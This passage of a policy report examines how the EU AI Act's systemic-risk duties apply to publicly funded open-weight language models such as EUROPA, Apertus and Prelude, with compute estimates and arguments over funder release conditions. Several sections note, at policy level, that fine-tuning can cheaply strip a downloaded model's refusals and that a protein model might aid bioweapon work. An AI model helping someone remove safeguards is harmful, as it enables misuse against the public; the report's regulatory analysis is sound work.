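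Releasing a model in stages doesn't postpone the duties. A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The Commission's examples include access through a hosted service and a copy on a customer's own machines. Supplying the model to partners in the first stage could therefore trigger all of Article 55. There is an exception for models that a company uses only internally, for processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exception does not cover models with systemic risk that a provider builds into its own system.

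### Evaluating and reducing risk

The evaluation duty fits open models fairly well. The developer must use standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It can do all of this before it publishes the weights. The Commission also expects fuller assessments before key decisions in a model's life, and publishing the weights is plainly one of them. After release, outside researchers can run their own tests without asking permission, which few developers of closed models allow. But if a later test finds a problem, the developer can't fix the copies people already have. Tests before release also may not predict what others will make of the weights.

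Mitigation is harder, because the request filters and account bans of a hosted service don't cover downloaded copies. The developer of an open model has to rely mainly on what it does before release. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or delay publication.

Article 55 doesn't specify how much systemic risk is acceptable. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code of July 2025, agree to define in advance which levels they will accept, and to release a model only if they judge its risk acceptable. Otherwise they must reduce the risk first, or restrict or withhold the model. They also agree to choose safeguards that are robust against attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning, and to take the method of release into account. One safeguard the code lists is staged access, such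 as not offering the weights for download at first.

This is the closest the EU rules come to banning open release. A signatory that found an unacceptable risk in an open release would have to change its plan or break its commitment. But the signatory writes its own criteria and makes the first judgement, and a developer under contract to publish the model has a reason to be lenient. The Commission can challenge that judgement, though a challenge would have little effect once the weights are out.

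A developer that doesn't sign the code must show by other means that it meets Article 55. The Commission suggests that the developer compare its measures with those in the code, and warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information. If the Commission fines a signatory, it may reduce the fine because of commitments the signatory has carried out.

Responsibility for modified copies is less clear. Under the guidelines, somebody who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's usual indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than it takes to fine-tune away a model's refusals. A hobbyist who removed the refusals and posted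 the result would normally have none of the provider's duties. Because the compute figure is only an indicator, the Commission could still argue that removing the refusals significantly changed the systemic risk, but it would then be pursuing an individual who might be anonymous or outside the EU.

The original developer may have to account for such changes. The Commission explains the one-third rule partly by saying that a provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, and the removal of refusals is among the most predictable.

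Lawmakers dealt with a similar problem more explicitly in July 2026, when they amended the Act to ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers a system not intended for this purpose only if such images are foreseeable without "significant technical modification" and the safeguards are inadequate. A recital adds that any corrective measures must be reasonable in view of the release strategy, "such as open-source releases". Article 55 has no such allowance. The developer of an open model could argue that the same reasoning should apply there, but the recital concerns a different article and a different kind of harm, so the argument has only limited legal force.

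### Incidents and security after download

Providers must track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office without undue delay and consider corrective measures. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and severe disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that hosts its model can search its logs for the cause of an incident, but the developer of an open model has no logs of what people do with their copies and would usually learn about an incident from the press, the police or another company.

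The provider can still look for problems by setting up a reporting address, following public forums and code repositories, and asking companies that use the model to pass on any problems they find. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. These channels are likely to work best for accidents in ordinary products. A criminal who runs the model on private hardware won't report anything, and investigators may never find out which model the criminal used.

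The cybersecurity duty changes most on the day of release. For a closed model, its main purpose is to prevent theft of the weights, which the Commission counts as a serious incident. Under the Code of Practice, the security commitments for a model end once its weights are publicly downloadable, because nobody then needs to steal them. Some protection is still sensible, particularly for the official download page, where an attacker could replace the model with a tampered version.

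Before release, the duty to protect the weights matters as much for an open model as for a closed one. If someone steals them during testing, the developer can no longer choose whether or when to publish. EUROPA's developers will train on shared public supercomputers, so their security will depend partly on the computing centres that run the machines. If a developer plans to open access in stages, the weights need the same protection for longer.

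### Correction, restriction and recall

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the Commission its strongest powers. The Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has identified, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, it can hold a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments. Although these measures are called "requests", a provider that ignores one can be fined.

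On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall in connection with specific incidents.

The Act defines recall for AI systems, the products built around models. A recall can mean returning the system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. The model's developer can't impose any of these on private copies of the weights, but it could ask people to delete them. Companies that offer the model to customers might well comply, partly because of their own legal duties.

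Restricting a model is more useful, provided the Commission does it early enough. A provider that notifies the Commission before training gives it months to ask questions and request changes to the release plan. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers include evaluating models before release. Its power to stop the publication of a model that nobody outside the developer has used is less certain, because most of the rules refer to models on the market. But few publicly funded teams would publish against the Commission's written objection.

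A developer asked to do the impossible and retrieve every copy of an open model would probably not be fined merely for failing, since the Act reserves fines for intentional or negligent conduct. The Commission could more easily show that the developer was negligent in releasing the model, for instance if the developer had skipped the evaluation or ignored its results. Once open weights are released, enforcement is therefore likely to focus on how sound the decision to publish them was.

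### The research exclusions

Many publicly funded models come from universities, and the Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out this pre-market phase, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

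Publishing a model tends to end both exclusions. The pre-market exclusion stops when the developer places the model on the market, and the Commission lists the first upload to a public repository as an example. Under the recital that explains the definition, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), the duty to comply still applies once a research model reaches the market.

Article 2(6) has no such time limit, but its "sole purpose" condition is hard to meet. Prelude's developers recommend the model only for research, yet its licence lets any company use it commercially. A research-only licence could support a claim to the exclusion, but the model would then fail the Commission's test for open source. Other projects will also struggle to find a licence that suits both the research exclusion and the open-source exemptions.

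A university's best remaining argument is that it didn't publish the model "in the course of a commercial activity", which is a condition in the definition of market supply. The Commission showed some sympathy for this argument when it raised its compute criterion for general-purpose models after a consultation, partly because the earlier examples included models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research. However, free distribution can still be commercial, and EU product rules allow a non-profit to carry out commercial activities. The argument is weaker for OpenEuroLLM because it has companies among its members and its funder wanted small businesses to adapt the model. It is weaker still for EUROPA, because a private company leads the work and the Commission expects businesses and public authorities to use the result.

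As the Commission reads the Act, the exclusion for early research doesn't remove the duty to notify before training ends. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the main training run and expects providers of models with systemic risk to manage the risks from then on, so a company that intends to release such a model can't safely treat the whole development period as exempt research.

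### The law in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the ceiling is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission promised special consideration for companies releasing their first model with systemic risk, but it wrote that promise for models that developers had trained or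 were planning in August 2025. EUROPA is due in 2027, which is probably too late to benefit.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain systems used in recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the amendments did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. They left Articles 51 to 55, 93 and 101 unchanged. Their only change to the chapter on general-purpose models removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU, so the Code of Practice remains voluntary.

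The threshold has not changed either, despite more than a year of growing pressure to raise it. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. The Commission's online edition of the Act still gave 10^25 FLOP in late November.

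The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council would normally have three months to object, so a higher threshold could take effect before EUROPA's planned release. If the presumption then no longer applied to the model, Domyn would regain the open-source exemptions and would not have to comply with Article 55, unless the Commission concluded that the model was among the most advanced anyway.

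## How close publicly funded models come to the threshold

None of Europe's best-known publicly funded models has reached the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Switzerland's Apertus is the closest, at about three-quarters of that figure, while OpenEuroLLM's Prelude is far below it. EUROPA might cross the threshold, but Domyn hasn't published the two numbers needed to tell.

### Models with published figures

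Prelude is the easiest case, because it is a dense model and OpenEuroLLM gives both its size and the amount of training text, about 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (9.095 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The token count fits the training schedule, since 1.19 million steps of about 8.39 million tokens each come to just under 10 trillion. Prelude's training compute is about one-eighteenth of the systemic-risk threshold, but more than five times the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. Turning Prelude into a chatbot will add compute, but training on another 100 billion tokens would raise the total by only 1%.

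Domyn Edge, a small model that Domyn released on 20 October, is further from the threshold. 葉 reported that it has 4 billion parameters and that Domyn trained it on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy. That works out to 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Prelude, even though Domyn Edge was trained on more text. For the 10-billion-parameter Domyn Small, *Domyn-Small* (2026) gives 9 trillion tokens of initial training, which works out to about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

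OpenEuroLLM has just begun training its 32-billion-parameter model and hasn't published a token count. If it uses 10 trillion tokens again, training will take 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take 52 trillion tokens.

The project's award of computing time is also very unlikely, on its own, to take the 32-billion-parameter model across the threshold. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced an award of over 10 million GPU hours (hours on one graphics processor) across LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the Apertus models, estimates that a team could train the 70-billion-parameter version in about 90 days on 4,096 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, including overheads. This comes to 8.8 million GPU hours for 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, 10 million hours would yield about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. LUMI and Leonardo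 would yield less per hour because their chips are older and slower, and the consortium needs some of the time for its other work.

The Apertus team estimates that training on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule of thumb gives 6.3 × 10^24, about 7% less, probably because it leaves out some of the operations that relate tokens to one another. The difference is well within the Commission's 30% margin, but a margin that wide could matter for a model close to the threshold.

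Apertus has since moved closer to the threshold. The Swiss team released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to *Apertus 1.5*, a guide from the Swiss web agency Liip. The team continued training the original model, adding 2 trillion tokens to the 70-billion-parameter version, according to the model card *Apertus v1.5 8B*. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, so the total is now about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A little over 5 trillion further tokens would take Apertus across the threshold. A public project could therefore acquire the extra duties through routine updates to a model whose earlier versions anyone can already download.

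| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domyn Edge | 4 billion | 13 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Prelude | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5% |
| OpenEuroLLM's next model | 32 billion | 10 trillion (assumed) | 1.9 × 10^24 | 19% |
| Apertus 70B, first version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | 67% |
| Apertus 70B, version 1.5 | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.6 × 10^24 | 76% |

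### EUROPA

EUROPA will probably be a mixture of experts, the design that the competition encouraged and that heise online expects the developers to use. It will cross the 10^25 threshold if the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens, exceeds about 1.67 × 10^24 (10^25 divided by six).

Domyn has published neither figure. Neither its June announcement (Domyn, 2026) nor its *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026), from July, describes the design or the amount of training text. The minimum size is also slightly ambiguous. The European Commission asked for "a computational capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters", which might allow a smaller model that performs like a larger one, whereas CINECA simply listed a minimum of 400 billion.

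For a model of about 500 billion parameters in total, the possibilities are very wide:

| Active parameters | Compute with 15 trillion tokens | Compute with 30 trillion tokens | Tokens needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 128 trillion |
| 40 billion | 3.6 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 41.7 trillion |
| 100 billion | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 16.7 trillion |
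| 500 billion (dense) | 4.5 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 trillion |

Developers have already built an open model similar to the one in the first row, with 400 billion parameters of which only 13 billion are active. They trained it on 17 trillion tokens, which works out at about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A model can therefore meet the competition's minimum size with less than a fifth of the compute used to train Apertus.

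The prize narrows the range. JUPITER, the largest EuroHPC machine, has about 24,000 Grace Hopper chips, and 2.5% of them is about 600. Over a year, these would provide about 5.3 million GPU hours, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP at the rate the Swiss team achieved. The other EuroHPC machines might raise the total to 6 or 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would be roughly half that if the 2.5% applies only to the part of each machine that EuroHPC allots, since the host countries keep the rest.

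Using eight-bit numbers could raise the total again, because recent chips can process them up to twice as fast as the usual sixteen-bit ones. Domyn used them for part of the training of its earlier Colosseum-355B. But mixture-of-experts models often use the hardware less efficiently, and Domyn will need some of the computing time for trial runs. The public award therefore plausibly provides about 3 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and most of that range is below the threshold. That would be enough to train a model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, but far too little to train a dense model with 500 billion parameters on the same text.

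Domyn also has its own large cluster, called Colosseum like the earlier model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*, reported that the cluster is in southern Italy and has close to 6,000 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips. Its rating of 115 exaflops, or 1.15 × 10^20 operations per second, almost certainly refers to very low-precision arithmetic, which suits running models better than training them. But even if a training run achieved only 4% of that rate, the cluster would perform 10^25 operations in about 25 days.

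Domyn has not announced that it will use the cluster for EUROPA. If it does, the public award will no longer limit the model's compute, and Domyn could choose whether the model crosses the threshold. It could keep the open-source exemptions by activating fewer parameters or training on less text, though this would probably make the model somewhat worse.

EUROPA could also be classified as a systemic-risk model without reaching 10^25 FLOP, because Article 51 covers models whose capabilities match the most advanced ones. The European Commission wanted the winning model to beat the best existing systems at a variety of tasks. If EUROPA fully achieved this, the extra duties would very likely apply to it.

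*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads Article 51 as also requiring that the model exhibit systemic risk as the Act defines it, so excellent benchmark scores alone might not be enough to classify a model under it. In any case, it would probably be hard for a model trained with around 10^25 FLOP and released in 2027 to match the leading models. EUROPA seems somewhat more likely to stay below the threshold than to cross it if Domyn trains it only on the public machines. If Domyn also uses Colosseum, a confident forecast isn't possible.

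### Why compute is an imperfect guide to danger

Regulators like training compute because developers can calculate it before they have a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the 10^25 figure as the most concrete of the Act's several ways to identify models with systemic risk. But compute measures only what went into training, and models trained with equal compute can have very different abilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, a better design or a more efficient training method can make a model more capable without extra compute. It considers compute thresholds most useful as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look.

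Apertus shows that model size and performance are only loosely related. In its developers' own tests, the first 70-billion-parameter version averaged 61.8% on reasoning and instruction-following. Among models less than half its size, OLMo-2-32B, a fully open American model, averaged 75.1%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B averaged 80.8%. On coding and mathematics, Apertus averaged 54.4%, below the 58.5% of SmolLM3, a fully open model with only 3 billion parameters.

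The Apertus team attributes part of the gap in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a program rewards correct answers. Most of the competing models had more of this training. Apertus did better than OLMo-2-32B on questions about regional cultures, one of its developers' main priorities. It is a useful multilingual model, but ranking these models by size or compute would give a regulator a poor idea of which ones write the best code.

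A model can also exceed the threshold without being close to the frontier. Domyn's Colosseum-355B was initially trained on 11 trillion tokens and then on another 2 trillion. If it is dense, that comes to about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the threshold. Yet Stanciuc reported in August 2026 that Domyn had compared the larger of its two released models with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted only around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP in early 2025, but more models behind the frontier will exceed that level as training gets cheaper.

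The opposite error is more worrying, because it leaves a dangerous model without the added duties. Annex XIII lists the Act's criteria for designating models below the threshold, and only one of them concerns compute. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it may be unable to designate some specialised ones. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that this happens with ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins.

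ESM3 works with a protein's sequence of building blocks, three-dimensional shape and biological function. A researcher supplies what is known, and the model fills in the rest. This could help in designing vaccines and treatments, but Qureshi and colleagues worry that it could also help in developing a biological weapon. They divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. The smallest of the three versions, with 1.4 billion parameters, is available for download. The developer offers the two larger ones only through a hosted service with safety filters.

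Their risk assessment is fairly weak evidence. They based it on ESM3's documentation and their own judgement, without experiments. They also acknowledge that their model of an attack simplifies practical obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access. Other researchers they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

Their legal argument is stronger. ESM3 does not process or generate human language, so it fails the language test in the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines also list models of weather or "physical systems" as examples that fall outside the rules. However, Annex XIII mentions biological sequences among the inputs and outputs to consider, which suggests that lawmakers had models like ESM3 in mind. The Commission's reading may therefore prevent it from acting on a warning sign listed in the Act.

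The paper gives the training compute of the smallest ESM3 model as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which needs correcting. Training 1.4 billion parameters on a single pass through 771 billion tokens would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The higher number almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The smallest version, which is the downloadable one, would then be about 1,500 times below the systemic-risk threshold and about 15 times below the Commission's 10^23 mark for general-purpose models. That makes it harder to bring under the current guidelines than the paper suggests. It also shows the weakness of a compute test more clearly, because a systemic-risk threshold ten or even a hundred times lower would still not cover the model.

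Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3, then revise its guidelines to cover models that do many tasks within one scientific field. Lawmakers could also amend the Act to let the Commission designate a risky model even if it is not general-purpose, but that would take much longer.

A European research grant could easily pay for a model similar to ESM3, which is not EU-funded. The call conditions might require the team to publish the weights, and as the Commission currently reads the Act, Article 55 would not require them to assess the risks first.

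## The case for open release without further funder conditions

A funder could respond to gaps like this by adding its own release condition. Many of the people who build and campaign for public AI in Europe would probably object. They mostly argue for openness in general and rarely discuss such conditions, but Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) come close in *European Public AI*, a policy brief co-published by the think tank Open Future. They want open-source development to be "a non-negotiable principle" for the EU's flagship models, and they want these models to be permanently open. They think anything less would waste a rare opportunity to build independent infrastructure.

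Tarkowski and Sieker also treat AI as a "normal technology" and focus on the dependencies and risks it creates today. If a publicly funded model is comparable to a database or a web browser, a safety check before release seems excessive, but the comparison is less reassuring if the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack.

### The public has already paid

The Free Software Foundation Europe campaigns under the slogan "Public Money? Public Code!", and its *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) applies the slogan to the Commission's new open-source strategy. The reasoning is that taxpayers pay for development, so they should be able to use the result. Copying a file also costs almost nothing, so restricting access excludes people without saving money. In the launch announcement for *Apertus*, Joshua Tan, who maintains a public service for running models like it, described AI as "a form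 of public infrastructure like highways, water, or electricity".

Open release also protects the public's investment if the developer is sold. Baker (2026), in *Europe and Open Source AI*, gives the example of MySQL, an open-source database that the American company Oracle came to own. Its founders were worried about Oracle's plans, so they used the open code to continue the project as MariaDB. Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project behind the Firefox browser, wants similar protection for all publicly funded assets. If somebody bought Domyn, a free licence would let others keep using and improving the weights it had already published.

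The European Commission has its own reason to favour publication, because one measure of success in its *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026) is the share of funded projects that commit to or deliver open-source or open-model outputs. Withholding a model after testing could lower that share for the programme that funded it.

However, being able to use a model is different from being able to download it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes weights alone as "inert" for everyone except a small elite with the money, computing power and engineers to run them. Most taxpayers would get more from a publicly funded hosted service, which doesn't require the developer to publish the weights. But without the weights, a hospital couldn't adapt the model to confidential records on its own machines.

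Tan's comparison with infrastructure is also compatible with a release condition, since engineers inspect a new bridge before the public may drive over it. Some of the harm would also fall on taxpayers if somebody misused the model they had paid for.

Many of the benefits come from models that a narrow funder condition wouldn't cover. The European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape* highlights a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde trained with 2 million GPU hours on the LUMI supercomputer. Even at the speed per GPU that the Apertus team achieved on newer chips, that training would have used only about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15% of the systemic-risk threshold. Tarkowski and Sieker acknowledge that many public-interest applications don't need extreme computing power. The public-money argument is therefore a good reason not to impose a safety condition on every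 funded model, but a weaker reason to exempt the most capable ones.

### Reproducing and examining the results

Scientists need to check each other's work, and the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) points out that access to source code helps them repeat and extend experiments. The strategy defines open source in terms of software, but the code is only a small part of what researchers need to reproduce a language model. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* therefore defines "truly open" to include data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics.

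The G7's digital ministers (2026) made a similar distinction in May, when they proposed four tiers of openness. Only the top two tiers include the training code, and only the highest always includes the full training data. A release in the third tier, "Open Weights AI", could satisfy the published terms of EUROPA's competition, so this argument supports a fuller release than those terms require.

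Downloadable weights also make research easier to replicate. Other scientists can repeat an experiment on a hosted model only while the provider keeps that exact version running. With a downloaded checkpoint, another laboratory could repeat it ten years later without asking permission from a developer whom the results might embarrass.

Open release may also help universities with copyright. Techdirt's *Public AI, Built On Open Source, Is The Way Forward* quotes Keller's argument that training stays within the text-and-data-mining exception for research organisations if the organisation doesn't commercialise the model and makes it available in line with its research mission. He gives publishing the weights under an open licence as an example. A university that could offer its model only as a paid service might therefore have a weaker copyright position, although free access for researchers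 might serve the same purpose as open release.

The main weakness of the reproducibility argument is that hardly anybody has the resources to repeat a large training run. Repeating the largest Apertus model's run would use up most of OpenEuroLLM's award of computing time. In practice, researchers study the data and checkpoints to test particular claims, and a developer could allow much of this under an access agreement. Somebody would then have to decide who counts as a researcher, and would be most likely to refuse small or unfriendly groups. That is a real drawback, but researchers can study many questions on smaller models that no sensible funder would restrict.

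Holding back only the weights of a truly dangerous model might not be enough, because a wealthy group could rebuild it with the full data and training code.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) identified the order as an export control from the Department of Commerce. The government lifted the controls within weeks, but Baker argues that the episode shows that decisions made outside Europe can cut off European access to leading models.

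Nine days before the order, the European Commission had warned about dependencies that other countries could "weaponise". It said the EU relied on foreign providers for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The Eclipse Foundation's *Europe Chooses Open Source* welcomed the strategy and called open source "a strategic foundation for European autonomy". Open Future's *Public AI and Europe’s Digital Sovereignty* describes an event where Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance recommended that small companies run open models on their own servers to avoid depending on cloud providers.

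Exempting smaller models from a release condition wouldn't fully answer this argument. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so a modest European model would mostly have duplicated what customers still had. To replace Fable or Mythos, Europe would need a model about as capable, which would be an obvious candidate for a release condition. The models Europe would want for independence are therefore also the ones that raise worries about misuse.

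Open release gives users more independence than European control of unpublished weights. If Europe holds the weights, a foreign government can't withdraw the model, even if they are never published. The EU could store copies at several supercomputing centres, license them to ministries and companies, and run a hosted service under European law, all beyond the reach of a US shutdown order. But a European government could still withdraw the model, and the company running the service could raise its prices. Published weights protect users against both risks.

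It is less clear how much independence one more open model would add. Baker reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. In mid-July, the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were also open and from Chinese companies. A European company that has downloaded one of these already has a model that nobody can take away.

Baker replies that access alone doesn't teach Europeans how a model was made or enable them to steer and replace it. That is probably true, but a European team would learn most of this by building a model, even if it didn't publish the weights. Full openness would mainly help everyone outside the team learn it too.

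Releasing weights also doesn't remove the need for skilled staff and hardware. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* notes that most European organisations adopting open weights must either build the surrounding tools themselves, with engineers whom Europe already struggles to retain, or accept a patchwork of third-party products. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that even the planned AI gigafactories may rely on large American cloud companies as anchor customers.

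Diplomacy is another way to secure access. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that leaders had discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced US models. Joining such a scheme might be faster than building a European equivalent, but Washington could presumably end it.

### Outside scrutiny

Baker expects opponents of open AI to argue that "secret is safer", and answers from her experience with Firefox. People used to ask Mozilla whether its open process made its products less secure. Mozilla let anybody follow and report bugs, relied on volunteers around the world and paid people who found security faults. In Baker's account, Firefox then raised the security standard for all browsers. She argues that outsiders can't see the dangers of closed technology and have to trust the brand.

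The same reasoning applies to some extent to language models. EUROPA is meant to work in 24 official languages, and no single test team is likely to know all of them well. If the weights are public, a group in Malta or Estonia can look for failures in its own language without the developer's invitation. Researchers can also examine the model's internal calculations, which they normally can't see through a hosted service.

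Firefox users install security fixes to protect themselves. A criminal misusing an AI model, however, would keep the old weights. Scrutiny after release can therefore improve the next model and protect honest users from accidents, but it does much less to prevent deliberate misuse of the weights already in circulation.

The European Commission is cautious about openness even for ordinary software. In its strategy, it acknowledges that people can use AI to find vulnerabilities in public code, so openness needs "appropriate mitigation measures". It also supports open-source AI models "taking into account the appropriate safeguards", but does not specify them.

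### The Open-Weight Paradox

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models may itself make the world less safe. This goes further than the arguments above, in which openness is a benefit to weigh against risk. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, focuses mainly on poorer countries. He cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of these offer the processors used for AI. Elsewhere, an organisation may have to choose between running a small open model on ordinary servers and sending its data abroad.

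If governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to use AI through informal channels, countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand to move to suppliers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk might not fall.

He supports this with evidence of people evading other restrictions. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

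Neither example involves a developer withholding a model's weights. The smuggling case shows that some chips got past the controls, but not how many the controls stopped. The survey shows that staff disobey company rules, perhaps often just to save time on ordinary work, but it is weak evidence about people who want to cause harm.

Gomes's comparison also has a difficulty. His argument depends on restriction moving people from supervised to unsupervised use, but people who run downloaded weights at home are already unsupervised. Gomes notes that local tools let people use a model without the monitoring that cloud services allow. If a funder offered EUROPA as a hosted service instead of publishing it, the developer would see more of what its users did. Total supervision would fall only if enough of them switched to another open model, where they would be about as unsupervised as if they had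 downloaded EUROPA.

The paradox is a stronger argument against a general ban on open models than against a condition on one European grant, because the condition would leave millions of other models available for download. Gomes is also more moderate than his title might suggest. He accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and recommends safety evaluations before release. He would prefer to build controls into the chips that run the models, but he also thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more use where auditors can examine it. A funder could conclude that it should offer a usable alternative whenever it withholds weights.

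### Whether a second check adds anything

Another argument is that a funder's own test before release would repeat checks the AI Act already requires, probably with less expertise. The Act obliges the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it and reduce the risks, and the AI Office supervises this work. Grant officers aren't specialists in cyberattacks or biological weapons, and funders would have to compete with the AI Office and developers for the few people who are.

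Baker gives some support to this view. In her experience, it is "nearly impossible" for people who aren't building a technology to make good technical and product decisions about it, so funders should leave these to the project's leaders. But she is writing about design decisions, which are different from deciding whether a model is safe for the public.

A second check would also take time, and a long dispute over the test results could leave the model outdated before its release. Officials could misuse the power to stop a release. Anthropic complained that the June order included no specific details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. A European funder with a vague right to stop a release might use it because a model gave embarrassing answers about a minister, or because a competing company had political connections.

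Further funder conditions could also create legal uncertainty, because a team might satisfy Article 55 and then fail the funder's test if the two defined unacceptable risk differently. Officials can also write rules that suit hosted models but that open projects can't follow. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, open-source projects could not have complied with the first draft of the Code of Practice. A later draft made acceptable-use policies optional, which the organisation defended because developers can hardly enforce them on models that people run locally. Each funder that wrote its own safety terms could repeat such mistakes.

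These are good reasons to avoid a vague or duplicate test, but the roles of the funder and the regulator are less separate than the argument assumes. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to publish weights. The funder does, and a developer without public money can keep a worrying model private without breaking any contract. A release condition would limit the funder's own demand. Without one, the funding contract pushes the developer to publish even when its evaluation results are borderline.

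The Act also does not settle whether public money should pay for a particular release. Funders often set conditions that the law does not impose. For example, Horizon Europe projects must focus on civil applications by default, although military research is legal. A funder could reasonably decide that some lawful releases are a poor use of its budget.

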